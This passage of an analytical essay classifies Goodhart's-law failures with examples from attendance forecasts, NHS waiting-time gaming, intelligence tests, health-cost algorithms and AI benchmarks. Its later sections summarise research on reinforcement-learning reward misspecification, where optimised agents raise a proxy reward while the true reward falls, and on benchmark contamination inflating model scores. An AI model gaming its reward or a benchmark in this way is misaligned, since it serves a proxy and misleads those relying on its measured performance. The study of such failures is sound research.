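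Steering events to improve a forecasting score is a Goodhart effect. A good score was evidence of useful knowledge as long as forecasters could not influence events, and optimising the score broke that connection. The mechanism is causal, and the case is also adversarial if one treats the forecaster as a separate agent with its own goal.

### One step or a loop

Manheim and Garrabrant's models describe a single round of optimisation, in which a regulator selects or intervenes and a relationship breaks. Performative prediction usually involves many rounds. One can divide the attendance example into yearly steps and call each one causal Goodhart, since the statistician learns from last year's data and then changes the situation by publishing a new forecast. The forecasts miss by 10, 5 and then 2.5 days. But when the forecast reaches 20 days, there is no error left to explain, and absence is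 higher than in any earlier year.

Classifying the steps is also not enough to determine whether the loop will settle, where it will settle or whether that outcome is good, which requires the theory of stable and optimal models. Still, this is a weak reason to add a fifth type. The causal, extremal and regressional types describe how a proxy diverges from a goal, whereas a loop results when the regulator keeps repairing the proxy. It would make more sense to record whether a failure happened once or in a loop as a separate label, alongside its mechanism and the actor responsible.

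Enlarging the state works unusually well here. Perdomo and colleagues assume that D(θ) never changes, so the same model always leads to the same data. If the state includes the published forecast, one fixed rule, 10 + 0.5θ, covers every year. A statistician who assumed a straight line could work out the rule from the first two years and predict the 17.5 days of absence in the third. Enlarging the state therefore explains the failure rather than relabelling it, provided that nothing else changes how families behave.

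The remedies support the same conclusion. Garrabrant's advice for causal failures was to sample instead of intervening. For the district, this means keeping the forecast private, which would hold absence at 10 days. Retraining, the usual response to changing data, doubles absence.

But a private forecast can't help the people it was meant to inform. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) instead studies forecasts of what will happen under each action people might take in response. In its simplified Covid-19 example, policymakers introduce social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many cases above 50%, and few cases follow. If the forecast puts that chance below 50%, they do nothing and many cases follow, so no single forecast can be right. But a forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few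 with it, and publishing both predictions does not make either false.

This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through actions that the forecaster can list. The district could publish one forecast for absence with visits from attendance officers and another without them. But families might still take either number as a sign of how many days it is normal to miss.

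## Is it a new type when a metric's meaning changes over time?

In the attendance example, the same rule linked the published forecast to pupils' absence every year. Many metrics are less stable. A school grade or a hospital waiting time can drift, meaning that what it indicates changes while its name and formula stay the same for decades.

A change in a metric's meaning over time does not require a fifth type. If the world changes for reasons unrelated to the metric, the result is not a Goodhart effect. If pressure on the metric changes what it indicates, causal or adversarial Goodhart usually explains each change. The best argument for a new type concerns many rounds in which agents find ways around a metric and the regulator repairs it.

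### Two causes of drift

A comment under *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* lists two causes of "proxy drift". Someone may optimise a proxy beyond the range where it is valid without any warning, or conditions may change in a way that affects only the proxy or only the quantity it measures. The commenter thought both were possible because the proxy and that quantity depend on some, but not all, of the same factors.

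This nearly separates drift caused by optimisation from other drift, but the comment leaves open why conditions changed. If tutors start drilling pupils on old test papers because the district pays for high scores, conditions have changed because of the metric.

In their reply to commentaries on *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2024), John, Caldwell and colleagues distinguish closed proxy failure, where optimising for a proxy makes it worse, from open proxy failure, which has causes outside the optimisation. Open failure is broader than drift because it includes proxies that were poor from the start. They say the distinction matters because relying more on the proxy may help in an open failure but tends to make a closed one worse.

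### Rising intelligence test scores

Average scores on standard intelligence tests rose for decades, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect. People may have become better at reasoning, or they may have scored higher at the same level of ability, for instance because the puzzles had become more familiar.

To separate these explanations, researchers check for measurement invariance. A test is invariant across cohorts (here, groups who took it in different years) if people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores whichever cohort they belong to:

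P(score | ability, cohort) = P(score | ability).

If this holds, a higher average must come from higher ability. Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers compare the parts of a test. In a simple model with one ability, the score on part j is

score_j = a_j + b_j × ability + error,

and invariance requires a_j and b_j to be the same in every cohort. Suppose a test has three parts and b_j is 2 for each. If ability rises by 1, all three scores should rise by 2 points on average. If they rise by 2, 2 and 6 points instead, no single increase in ability explains all three. The simplest explanation is that ability rose by 1 and something else added 4 points to the third part. Such a shift is called uniform bias if it is the same at every level of ability.

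Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) examined five tests in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* They had original data on a Dutch adult intelligence test (1967 to 1999), a Dutch aptitude test (1984 to 1995) and a Dutch children's test (1982 to 1993), and they reanalysed two datasets published by other researchers. They used multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, which fits a model like the one above to several cohorts at once and checks whether the same values fit every cohort.

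They concluded that the tests were not invariant across cohorts, with uniform bias in some parts but not others. The score gains therefore did not come only from the abilities the tests were supposed to measure, although those abilities may have risen too.

Researchers have since used measurement-invariant scores to track test performance in German-speaking countries. On one reasoning test, performance stagnated between 2001 and 2011 and then improved. Across a wider set of tests from 1996 to 2018, the changes followed no consistent pattern.

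The scope condition excludes this kind of drift as long as optimisation did not cause it. Nobody appears to have rewarded whole generations for higher scores on these tests, so the case resembles the earlier one in which families who spoke other languages moved into the district. But a check for invariance can show only that a score's meaning has changed, not why. If schools had drilled pupils on such puzzles to raise their scores, the same analysis could have given the same result, which would then have been evidence of a Goodhart effect.

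The cause also affects the remedy. If puzzles have simply become more familiar, the publisher can recalibrate the test on a new sample and people can go on using it. If schools are drilling pupils, the recalibrated scores will become misleading again as the drilling continues.

### Waiting times in England

Comparing places with and without pressure can show whether the pressure caused a change. Between 2001 and 2005, England gave each National Health Service (NHS) trust an annual rating of zero to three stars. Trusts are organisations that run services such as hospitals and ambulances. The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets, and chief executives whose trusts missed those targets risked losing their jobs. Wales and Northern Ireland did not use star ratings.

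*Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares reported waiting times. The number of people in England who had waited more than nine months for a first planned hospital admission fell from 185,000 in March 1998 to 41 in March 2005. The share of patients who spent over four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Between 2001 and 2003, long waits for admission became less common in England and more common in Wales and Northern Ireland.

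These differences suggest that the targets strongly affected the reported figures. Much of the improvement may have been real. After spot checks at 55 trusts, the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, concluded that reporting errors did not undermine the national trends. But Bevan and Hood say that some data were manipulated to meet targets, and they doubt that auditors were well equipped to detect gaming.

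One target required general practices, where people see a family doctor, to offer every patient an appointment within two working days. Many practices responded by refusing to book appointments further ahead, which changed what appointments there were to count. In a survey, 30% of patients said their practice did not let them book three or more working days in advance.

Suppose 100 people call a doctor's practice each week, and 70 get an appointment within two days while 30 get a later one. If the practice instead tells those 30 to call again nearer the time, the share of its appointments that fall within two days of the call rises from 70% to 100%, but nobody sees a doctor any sooner. The share previously indicated how quickly patients could get an appointment, and it now also reflects the booking rule.

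A figure can also remain accurate while becoming a worse sign of good care. Eye clinics in Bristol met a target for new patients' waiting times by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. An estimated 25 or more patients lost their vision over two years as a result. A short wait for a first appointment might otherwise have suggested a well-run clinic, but here it was partly a result of neglecting existing patients.

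### Which of the four types explains these changes?

The booking rule fits causal Goodhart because it affects the reported figure separately from how quickly patients can see a doctor, and the practices changed it. Garrabrant's sampling test leads to the same classification. If the government had looked for practices with high figures before setting a target, it would probably have found ones where patients could see a doctor quickly.

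The case is also adversarial, and is a cobra effect, because the practices were separate parties responding to an incentive. They need not have been hostile. In *What's measured is what matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) describe "reactive gamers", who broadly share the government's goals but game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity. "Honest triers" also share those goals but do not manipulate their figures. Bevan and Hood warn that honest providers may learn what they lose by not gaming, and start gaming too.

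Gaming can gradually change what a metric means even if the target and the formula never change. Suppose 20% of practices game the target at first, and a quarter of the honest ones join them each year. The share rises to 40% after one year, 55% after two and 66% after three. A perfect reported figure becomes weaker evidence of quick access every year, but each new case of gaming is an ordinary cobra effect.

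Extremal Goodhart explains less about a metric whose meaning changes over time. In the earlier example of a change in regime, reading scores above 80 were misleading, but a score of 75 would have stayed reliable however long the district used the test. When a metric drifts, a score of 75 can be reliable in the first year and misleading in the fifth.

The two are easy to confuse in yearly averages. If the typical programme's score rises from 70 to 90 over ten years, more programmes enter the misleading range and scores become a worse guide overall, even though each score means what it always did. To tell the difference, the district would have to compare programmes with the same score in different years, as a check for measurement invariance does. One could still write drift as a change in regime by adding the date to the state, but this explains nothing unless one can identify what changed.

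### The proxy treadmill

Each change so far has involved a familiar mechanism, but over many rounds a pattern can appear that none of the four definitions describes. John and colleagues call it the proxy treadmill, a term from Dakota McCoy and David Haig's work on pregnancy. Agents find an easier way to produce a proxy, the regulator demands more of it or changes the requirements, and the agents look for another way.

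In the original example, a hormone indicated to the mother's body early in pregnancy that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved to produce a similar hormone, which improved their chances of survival. Mothers then evolved to require more of it and embryos to produce more, until the quantities became enormous. Mutations also changed the hormone itself, for instance so that it stayed in the blood longer.

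John and colleagues expect a treadmill to make signals unstable. The amounts tend to escalate, as with inflated school grades, and the requirements to become more elaborate, as when schools start to consider extracurricular activities too. A metric that has become less informative can also survive because anyone who abandons it alone is put at a disadvantage. When Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation, no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually dropped the policy.

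The reading tests show how a series of repairs can go wrong even if every repair works at first. Suppose a programme's score is its pupils' ability plus the effect of preparing for that particular test. Ability has a standard deviation of 1, and preparation is unrelated to it. The district introduces a new test every two years. Nobody has prepared for a new test in its first year, but by the second year the effect of preparation has a standard deviation of 0.5. Companies get better at analysing tests, so this figure doubles with each new one. The correlation between score and ability is then:

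| Test | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Second | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Third | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The same kind of cobra effect spoils all three tests. But that label alone isn't enough to predict the decline in the last column, because the decline depends on how quickly companies learn compared with how often the district replaces the test.

In a commentary on John and colleagues' paper, the biologist Keith Harris makes a similar point about animal signals such as the peacock's tail. Harris compares how fast observers change their preference for a signal, how fast animals invest more in it, and how fast it becomes easier to produce. If preferences change fastest and the difficulty of producing the signal hardly changes, a hard-to-produce signal can stay reliable. If the difficulty falls faster than investment rises, even hard-to-produce signals will eventually inflate,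 unless investment grows very slowly. Slow changes in preference let inflated signals last longer, which slows the treadmill. Harris notes that researchers have not yet modelled how signals behave when they become easier to produce over time.

### New mechanism or old ones in series?

The strongest reason to treat the treadmill as a separate type is that enlarging the state works poorly for it. Enlarging the state worked for the attendance forecasts because families always responded the same way, but on a treadmill, agents keep searching for new responses. The district could write a fixed rule in advance only if it knew which tricks the companies had yet to discover.

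The treadmill is hard to predict, but that does not make it a new mechanism. Once a company has found a trick, the district can usually classify it as, for example, causal metric manipulation or selection of lucky pupils. The treadmill is a series of such failures, and a series can have properties that no single failure has without being another type of failure. John and colleagues present the treadmill as a "second-order dynamic" that results from proxy failure. In an appendix, they relate Manheim and Garrabrant's four types to their own account of how proxies fail, and they do not propose the treadmill as a fifth.

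The ratchet effect is a harder case for this view. Bevan and Hood describe it as a well-documented problem in the Soviet economy. Planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so managers who expected to stay in their jobs had a reason not to exceed the target by much, even if they easily could. This failure cannot occur in a single round, because a manager holds back only to avoid a higher target later.

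For example, suppose the district pays a tutoring company a bonus each year that its pupils' average reading score rises by at least 2 points. The company knows how to improve its lessons enough to add 6 points. It earns one bonus if it makes every improvement at once, but three if it spreads them over three years. If it spreads them out, pupils in the first two years read less well than they could have, and the annual gain no longer measures what the company can do.

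Even this case reduces to an existing type if one treats the whole three-year contract as the metric. The company is then maximising its total bonus, and the result is a cobra effect, although one cannot see the incentive by looking at each year separately. This description also predicts that a company in the last year of its contract has no reason to hold back.

The remedies are a better reason to label repeated failures separately. Anyone managing a treadmill has to decide when to change the metric as well as what to change it to. In their reply to the commentaries, John and colleagues suggest that regulators could change proxies at intervals long enough for agents to improve on each one, but too short for them to learn to game it. Bevan and Hood similarly recommend more uncertainty about how performance will be assessed, and systematic audits.

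In the reading example, a new test every year would keep the correlation at 1.00. But the district would struggle to tell whether pupils were reading better than the year before, because the tests would differ. It could repeat some questions each year to make the results comparable, but the companies could prepare for those.

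## Does a proxy that never tracked the goal count as a Goodhart failure?

Some measures, unlike a drifting metric, never indicated what people thought they did. Suppose the district's reading test is timed and taken on a computer, with passages so easy that the score depends only on how fast pupils type, and typing speed is unrelated to reading ability. If the district renews the programmes with the highest scores, it will keep those whose pupils type fast but read no better than average.

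This is not a Goodhart effect by the original definitions. Garrabrant described a proxy as something that "was observed to correlate" with the goal, and the definition from Manheim and Garrabrant requires a relationship that can collapse. Here the correlation is zero both before and after the district selects programmes. The scope condition also requires that optimisation cause the failure, and it did not, because the district would have done equally well by choosing programmes at random.

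The answer is less clear if the district intervenes. Suppose it tells every programme to raise its scores, and the programmes replace some of their reading lessons with typing lessons. Scores go up and reading ability goes down. Optimisation has done harm, and the harm is causal by Garrabrant's sampling test, because choosing among existing programmes would have left reading ability at the average. But scores and reading ability were unrelated before and are now opposed, so calling this a "collapse" stretches the word's meaning.

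### Construct validity

A measure has construct validity if it captures the concept it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test for things they can't observe directly, such as personality traits. Cronbach and Meehl wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) after a committee of the American Psychological Association had tried to specify what people should investigate before publishing a test.

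One way to check a test is to see whether its scores correlate strongly with those from tests of the same concept (convergent validity) and less strongly with those from tests of different concepts (discriminant validity). The typing-dependent test would fail both checks, since its scores would correlate much more strongly with those from a typing test than with those from another reading test.

A test that never tracked the goal might still be very reliable, in that a pupil who took it twice would get nearly the same score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, notes that AI benchmarks can likewise give the same score each time while missing much of what they are supposed to measure.

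*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a framework with four stages: a broad background concept, a more precise version of it, the instrument and the resulting measurements. For the district, the background concept might be good reading, and the more precise version might be the ability to understand an unfamiliar text. The instrument would be the computer test, and the measurements would be the scores. A mistake at any stage can make the scores invalid before anyone optimises them. But if the district cannot decide what it means by good reading, it has a problem with its goal as well as its proxy.

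### Is a useless proxy the limit of regressional Goodhart?

An invalid proxy might look like an extreme case of regressional Goodhart, in which the score is all noise. If the proxy M and the goal G are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected goal value for a given proxy value is that value times the correlation between M and G. The table also shows the correlation that remains among the top 1% of scores.

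| Correlation overall | Expected goal value at M = 3 | Correlation in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.10 |

The expected goal value falls smoothly as the proxy gets worse, with no break at the point where the proxy doesn't track the goal at all. The wording of regressional Goodhart also fits every row.

The simple model does not fit every row, however. If M = G + noise and the noise is independent of the goal, then

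Cov(G, M) = Var(G) + Cov(G, noise) = Var(G).

This is positive unless every programme has the same goal value, so the correlation cannot be zero or negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the correlation as 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the noise divided by that of the goal. A correlation of 0.1 requires noise with 99 times the variance of the goal, and 0.01 requires 9,999 times. More noise brings the correlation closer to zero, but the model cannot represent a proxy that is completely useless or harmful.

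One can still write a harmful proxy as the goal plus an error if the error may depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi study this case for normal variables. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. For high thresholds, the expected goal value is then approximately the threshold times

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

This is negative only if c is below −a. That can't happen if the goal varies more than the error (a > b), as Majka and El-Mhamdi assume, because c is never below −√(ab), which is then greater than −a.

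For the last row of the table, a is 1, b is 2.6 and c is −1.3. When the goal value rises by 1, the error falls by 1.3 on average, which more than cancels the improvement. This could happen if software scored pupils by how quickly they turned the pages, and weak readers skipped most of the text. Calling this error "noise" would be misleading, because it depends systematically on what the district wants to know.

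For regressional cases, Garrabrant advises choosing the option with the highest proxy value. Doing so gains nothing when the correlation is zero and does harm when it is negative. In the last row, the district loses out because the correlation is negative, not because selection weakens it from −0.3 to −0.10, though one could call that weakening a collapse. In the earlier case of heavy-tailed noise, by contrast, a proxy with a positive correlation overall becomes harmful only among the top scorers.

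### Correlations found by chance

Garrabrant's phrase "observed to correlate" leaves room for a proxy that correlated with the goal only in the sample that someone happened to observe.

Suppose the district wants a cheap substitute for a reading test. It has 20 programmes whose pupils' reading ability it knows well, and it tries out 40 indicators on them, such as attendance at parents' evenings. Even if all 40 are unrelated to reading and to one another, the best of them will typically have a correlation of almost 0.5 with reading in those 20 programmes. That indicator will not predict reading ability in other programmes.

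The failure came from selecting the indicator, not from selecting programmes, because the indicator never had a real relationship with reading. The district chose the indicator with the highest sample correlation out of 40, and a sample correlation is a noisy measure of the true correlation. This is ordinary regressional Goodhart, with the true correlation as the goal and the sample correlation as the metric. Garrabrant's remedy of a second proxy with independent errors also works here. The second proxy would be the correlation in a new set of programmes, which has an expected value of zero for the chosen indicator.

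If the district had tried only one indicator and planned to use it whatever the result, the same false correlation would have been bad luck. Whether optimisation caused a failure like this therefore depends on how people found the proxy.

### Correlations with an ignored cause

A correlation can also be real but hold for a different reason than people assume. In a 2020 *Nature* article, reprinted for students in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus warn that the correlations algorithms exploit are often by-products of more important social relationships.

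Manheim and Garrabrant model two versions of this. In one, an "ignored shared cause", the regulator thinks the goal and metric are directly linked, but both depend on a third factor. The metric is a valid proxy only while that factor varies, as with time spent reading at home in the earlier example.

The size of a language model may be such a factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that size predicts benchmark results so strongly that common methods for extracting "capabilities" from those results largely measure size instead. Suppose a law firm uses a mathematics benchmark as a proxy for how good a model is at legal work, and that legal skill and mathematics scores each equal the effect of size plus an independent factor. If the effect of size has a variance of 4 and the independent factors each have a variance of 1, the correlation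 between legal skill and mathematics scores is 0.8 across all models but zero among models of the same size.

If the firm picks the top scorers and they are all the largest size available, its selection has removed the variation in size that made the benchmark useful. Manheim and Garrabrant say this resembles extremal Goodhart. But if the firm's computers could only run one size of model, the benchmark was useless to the firm from the start. A benchmark's validity can therefore depend on the decision it is used for.

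In an "ignored additional cause", the metric depends on both the goal and something else the regulator has overlooked. The best-documented example comes from American health care.

### Health costs as a measure of medical need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm for choosing patients for these programmes. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, without using race as an input, and health systems treated the prediction as a measure of need.

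The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

The algorithm predicted costs reasonably well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients with the same number of chronic conditions as White patients cost $1,801 less per year. The researchers attribute this to unequal access to care and to other differences in how patients and the health system interact.

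To estimate the effect on admissions, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of automatically identified patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues describe cost and need as highly correlated, since sicker patients need and receive more care on average. But cost was a flawed proxy because it also depended on access to care, which differed between the groups.

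A simple model shows how much of this problem comes from selection. Suppose cost equals need plus access plus chance, where need and chance are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Access is 0 (good) for half of the patients and −1 (poor) for the other half. Among patients with a cost of 1, those with good access have an expected need of 0.5 and those with poor access have an expected need of 1. At a cost of 3, the figures are 1.5 and 2. The gap is 0.5 at both costs, so stricter selection did not create it.

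Stricter selection does amplify the existing measurement error, though, by making admissions more unequal. The two groups are equally sick, but with a cut-off of 0, the programme admits about two patients with good access for each patient with poor access. With a cut-off of 3, it admits about seven.

Manheim and Garrabrant would class this, like parental help in the earlier tutoring example, as either a worsened regressional effect or model insufficiency, depending on what errors the developers expected. A hospital would not learn from either label, or from an overall correlation, that the errors fall mainly on one group of patients.

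Changing what the algorithm predicted was the most effective remedy. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new versions in the same way on different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the outcome was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the original finding on about 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The index reduced the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score from 48,772 to 7,758, or by 84%. Raising the cut-off less aggressively would have reduced the inequality in admissions without correcting the underlying error.

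### Do AI benchmarks measure what they are supposed to?

Developers compare language models using benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a scoring rule. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

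*The Benchmark Trap* concludes from such evidence that many benchmarks are "largely useless, misleading" and oversold. The review doesn't support a conclusion that strong. A benchmark may be valid even if its creators never showed that it was, and the review assessed how people had designed and justified the benchmarks, not how well the scores predicted anything.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the scores more directly in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models similarly. One question in BBQ, a social bias benchmark, says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that you can't tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy scores correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than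 with other bias benchmarks, so a developer who used these scores to choose the least biased model might just be choosing the best reasoner.

In another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, models use details that include race and gender to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, and they score lower if their predictions differ between groups. Models with higher scores tended to do worse on knowledge benchmarks. Desai and colleagues suggest that models which know more about real inequalities may show larger differences in their answers. If so, selecting for high fairness scores could favour models that know less.

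Weak correlations do not prove that a benchmark is invalid because, as Desai and colleagues caution, a concept such as bias may have several parts that need not correlate. They also found that scoring format was a better predictor than shared concept of how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models, so two benchmarks can agree for reasons unrelated to what they are supposed to measure.

An invalid claim and a Goodhart effect can occur in the same benchmark. Bean and colleagues think that GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, is generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but that its connection to logical reasoning in general needs more justification. That gap existed before anyone trained a model to do well on the benchmark. They also report that models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions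 had got into training data. If developers' efforts to raise their scores caused this, it is a Goodhart effect. Writing new questions would deal with the leaked questions, but would not show that grade-school mathematics is a good test of reasoning.

### Does the difference matter in practice?

A district that has picked a disappointing programme may not care whether its test was always useless or became useless under pressure, because the result looks the same and the district has to find out what went wrong either way. This is a good reason to include invalid proxies in a checklist for people who use metrics, but a weaker reason to call them a type of Goodhart failure, because the two problems have different remedies.

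Suppose the district selected programmes with scores close to 5 and found that their pupils read no better than average. This could be extremal Goodhart, as in the earlier example where ability and score had a correlation of 0.8 but a circular boundary forced ability down to zero at the highest scores. Or the test could be measuring typing rather than reading. Programmes with a score of 1 would have an expected ability of 0.8 in the first case and 0 in the second. The district could therefore solve the first problem by optimising less, but would need a new test to solve the second.

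This comparison needs a trustworthy measure of reading ability, even if the district can afford to use it on only a few programmes. It also needs some programmes that the district did not select for their high scores, because records on only the selected programmes would show average readers in both cases.

Checking a metric's validity before using it is not enough either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, argues that a proxy needs validation under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide. A reading test could pass every check in programmes whose staff have never heard of it, then fail in the first year the district pays for high scores.

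## Does combining several metrics into one target add a new type?

A district can combine separate measures of comprehension, vocabulary and attendance into one index instead of relying on a single test. Even if each measure is valid, the index can still favour the wrong programmes.

If one decision-maker has a clear goal, combining metrics adds no new way for a proxy to fail. Wrong weights and omitted qualities lead to regressional, extremal or causal failures, depending on the options available and on whether anyone intervenes. Combining the goals of several people is a different problem, because there may be no single goal to compare the combined metric against.

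### Is an index just another metric?

Manheim and Garrabrant discuss a single metric because they consider it the ideal case for explaining Goodhart effects. They claim in a footnote, without giving an argument, that several metrics lead to similar dynamics. One simple argument is that a weighted index assigns one number to each state, so it is a metric in their sense. Separate pass marks can also be reduced to a single metric. Renewing every programme that scores at least 60 on both of two tests is the same as using the lower score as the metric, with a threshold of 60.

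One can rewrite any rule for accepting programmes in this way. The rewriting always works, as enlarging the state does, so it explains nothing about a particular failure.

Combining metrics can also reduce Goodhart failure. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, recommends combining several reward models in a weighted sum to reduce the mismatch between a single model and the true objective. If the models measure the same quality with independent errors, averaging their scores reduces regressional Goodhart.

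The textbook also suggests separate reward models for different qualities, such as one for factual accuracy and another for completeness. The weights then also determine how much accuracy a system should give up for a more complete answer.

### An index with the wrong weights

Suppose a tutoring programme can improve pupils' comprehension and their vocabulary, and the district values both equally. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, total effort is 1, and the district measures both perfectly. The goal is G = q₁ + q₂, where q₁ is comprehension and q₂ is vocabulary, but the index is M = 3q₁ + q₂. Maximising different versions of the index gives these results:

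| Weights in the index | Effort on comprehension | Effort on vocabulary | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.34 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.26 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.09 |
| Vocabulary left out | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

With weights of 3 to 1, the district loses about a tenth of the quality it could have had. No measurement is noisy and both components are valid, so it may seem that none of the four types applies. But one can rewrite the index as

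M / 2 = G + (q₁ − q₂) / 2.

The index, on a suitable scale, is the goal plus an error that depends on how lopsided the programme is.

If the district only chooses among existing programmes, and the two qualities are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, this error is independent of G. The equation is then exactly the simple model of regressional Goodhart, with lopsidedness as the noise. The correlation between index and goal is 0.89.

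The limit on effort changes this. For a programme that divides its effort equally, M / 2 and G are both 1.41, but for the programme with the highest index, M / 2 is 1.58 and G is only 1.26. The limit has the same effect as the circle in Garrabrant's example of extremal Goodhart. Without the limit, only the regressional error would remain.

Model insufficiency can also explain why the district chose the wrong weights. If comprehension and vocabulary were equal in every programme it had observed, weights of 3 to 1 would have fitted the data as well as 2 to 2. The index would then have been accurate for those programmes but wrong for the lopsided ones that optimisation produced. If this explanation is right, data on a few lopsided programmes would reveal the mistake.

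It does not cover every badly weighted index. Suppose the district's existing programmes all use their full effort, with splits ranging from equal shares to 0.9 and 0.1. The index ranks them in reverse order of total quality before the district selects any. For that group of programmes, the index is an invalid proxy, and its failure is not a Goodhart effect.

### How often do wrong weights do harm?

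Karwowski, Bai and colleagues analyse wrong weights in a more general setting in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They describe an AI system's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later actions less. Any reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the angle between the proxy's weights and the true reward's weights measures how far apart the two rewards are. The possible behaviours form a shape with flat sides. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, optimising the proxy from inside the shape at first raises the true reward too. When the system reaches a side, it can only continue along it, and the true reward may fall.

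The tutoring example behaves similarly, although its boundary is curved. The angle between the 3-to-1 index and the goal is about 27 degrees. If a programme starts with comprehension at 0.2 and vocabulary at 0.6, and always changes in the direction that raises the index fastest, its total quality rises from 0.8 to 1.41, then falls to 1.26 while the index continues to rise.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how common such declines are by mixing the true reward with another randomly chosen reward in different proportions and optimising the mixtures in small simulated environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. They also showed that stopping optimisation early can avoid the decline, if designers know the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true reward. This worked in every test, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending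 on the environment. Stopping early resembles Garrabrant's advice for extremal failures. Correcting the weights would be better, but designers may not know the right ones.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, use "misweighting" for a proxy that includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. They tested four such rewards and list only one as causing the true reward to drop, in a traffic simulation where the penalty for changing lanes was too small. But in the Atari game Riverraid, training for longer on another of the four eventually lowered the true reward too.

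In their simulation of a Covid-19 epidemic, leaving a term out of the reward did more damage than giving one too little weight. The true reward included public health, the economy and political costs. When the researchers made the penalty for harm to health too small, they saw no drop in the true reward. When they left out political costs, larger models learned to impose strict social distancing before many signs of infection were visible. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but at a high political cost. Two rewards are too few to show that omissions are generally worse than wrong weights.

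### Qualities that nobody measures

In the tutoring example, leaving out vocabulary is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. Neth still distinguishes proxies that omit a feature from those that weight it wrongly. The difference matters in practice because a district can correct the weight on vocabulary if it has the data, but otherwise has to find a way to measure vocabulary first.

Economists have studied this problem for decades. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) tries to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well. One of its examples is the debate about paying teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

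In their model, an employee divides limited attention among several tasks. If an hour of work is equally burdensome on every task, the employee will spend it on the task that pays most. An employer cannot pay for a task it cannot measure, so a bonus for any other task draws attention away from the unmeasured one.

Suppose a tutor enjoys teaching up to 20 hours a week, and the value of the work is the number of hours spent on tested skills multiplied by the number spent on everything else. With a fixed wage, the tutor is willing to spend 10 hours on each, which gives a value of 100. With a bonus for test scores, the tutor might work 25 hours, all on tested skills, and the value would be 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when the unmeasured task is essential in this way, the best contract pays no bonus.

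The result holds only if the tasks compete for attention. The researchers found that a larger bonus for basic skills becomes worthwhile if teaching those skills makes it easier to teach more advanced ones.

According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) implies that an employer whose accounts give the wrong weights to contributions to profit should weaken the incentives it offers. Baker showed that pay based on anything other than the employer's actual objective generally fails to produce the best possible effort, even if the employee does not mind risk.

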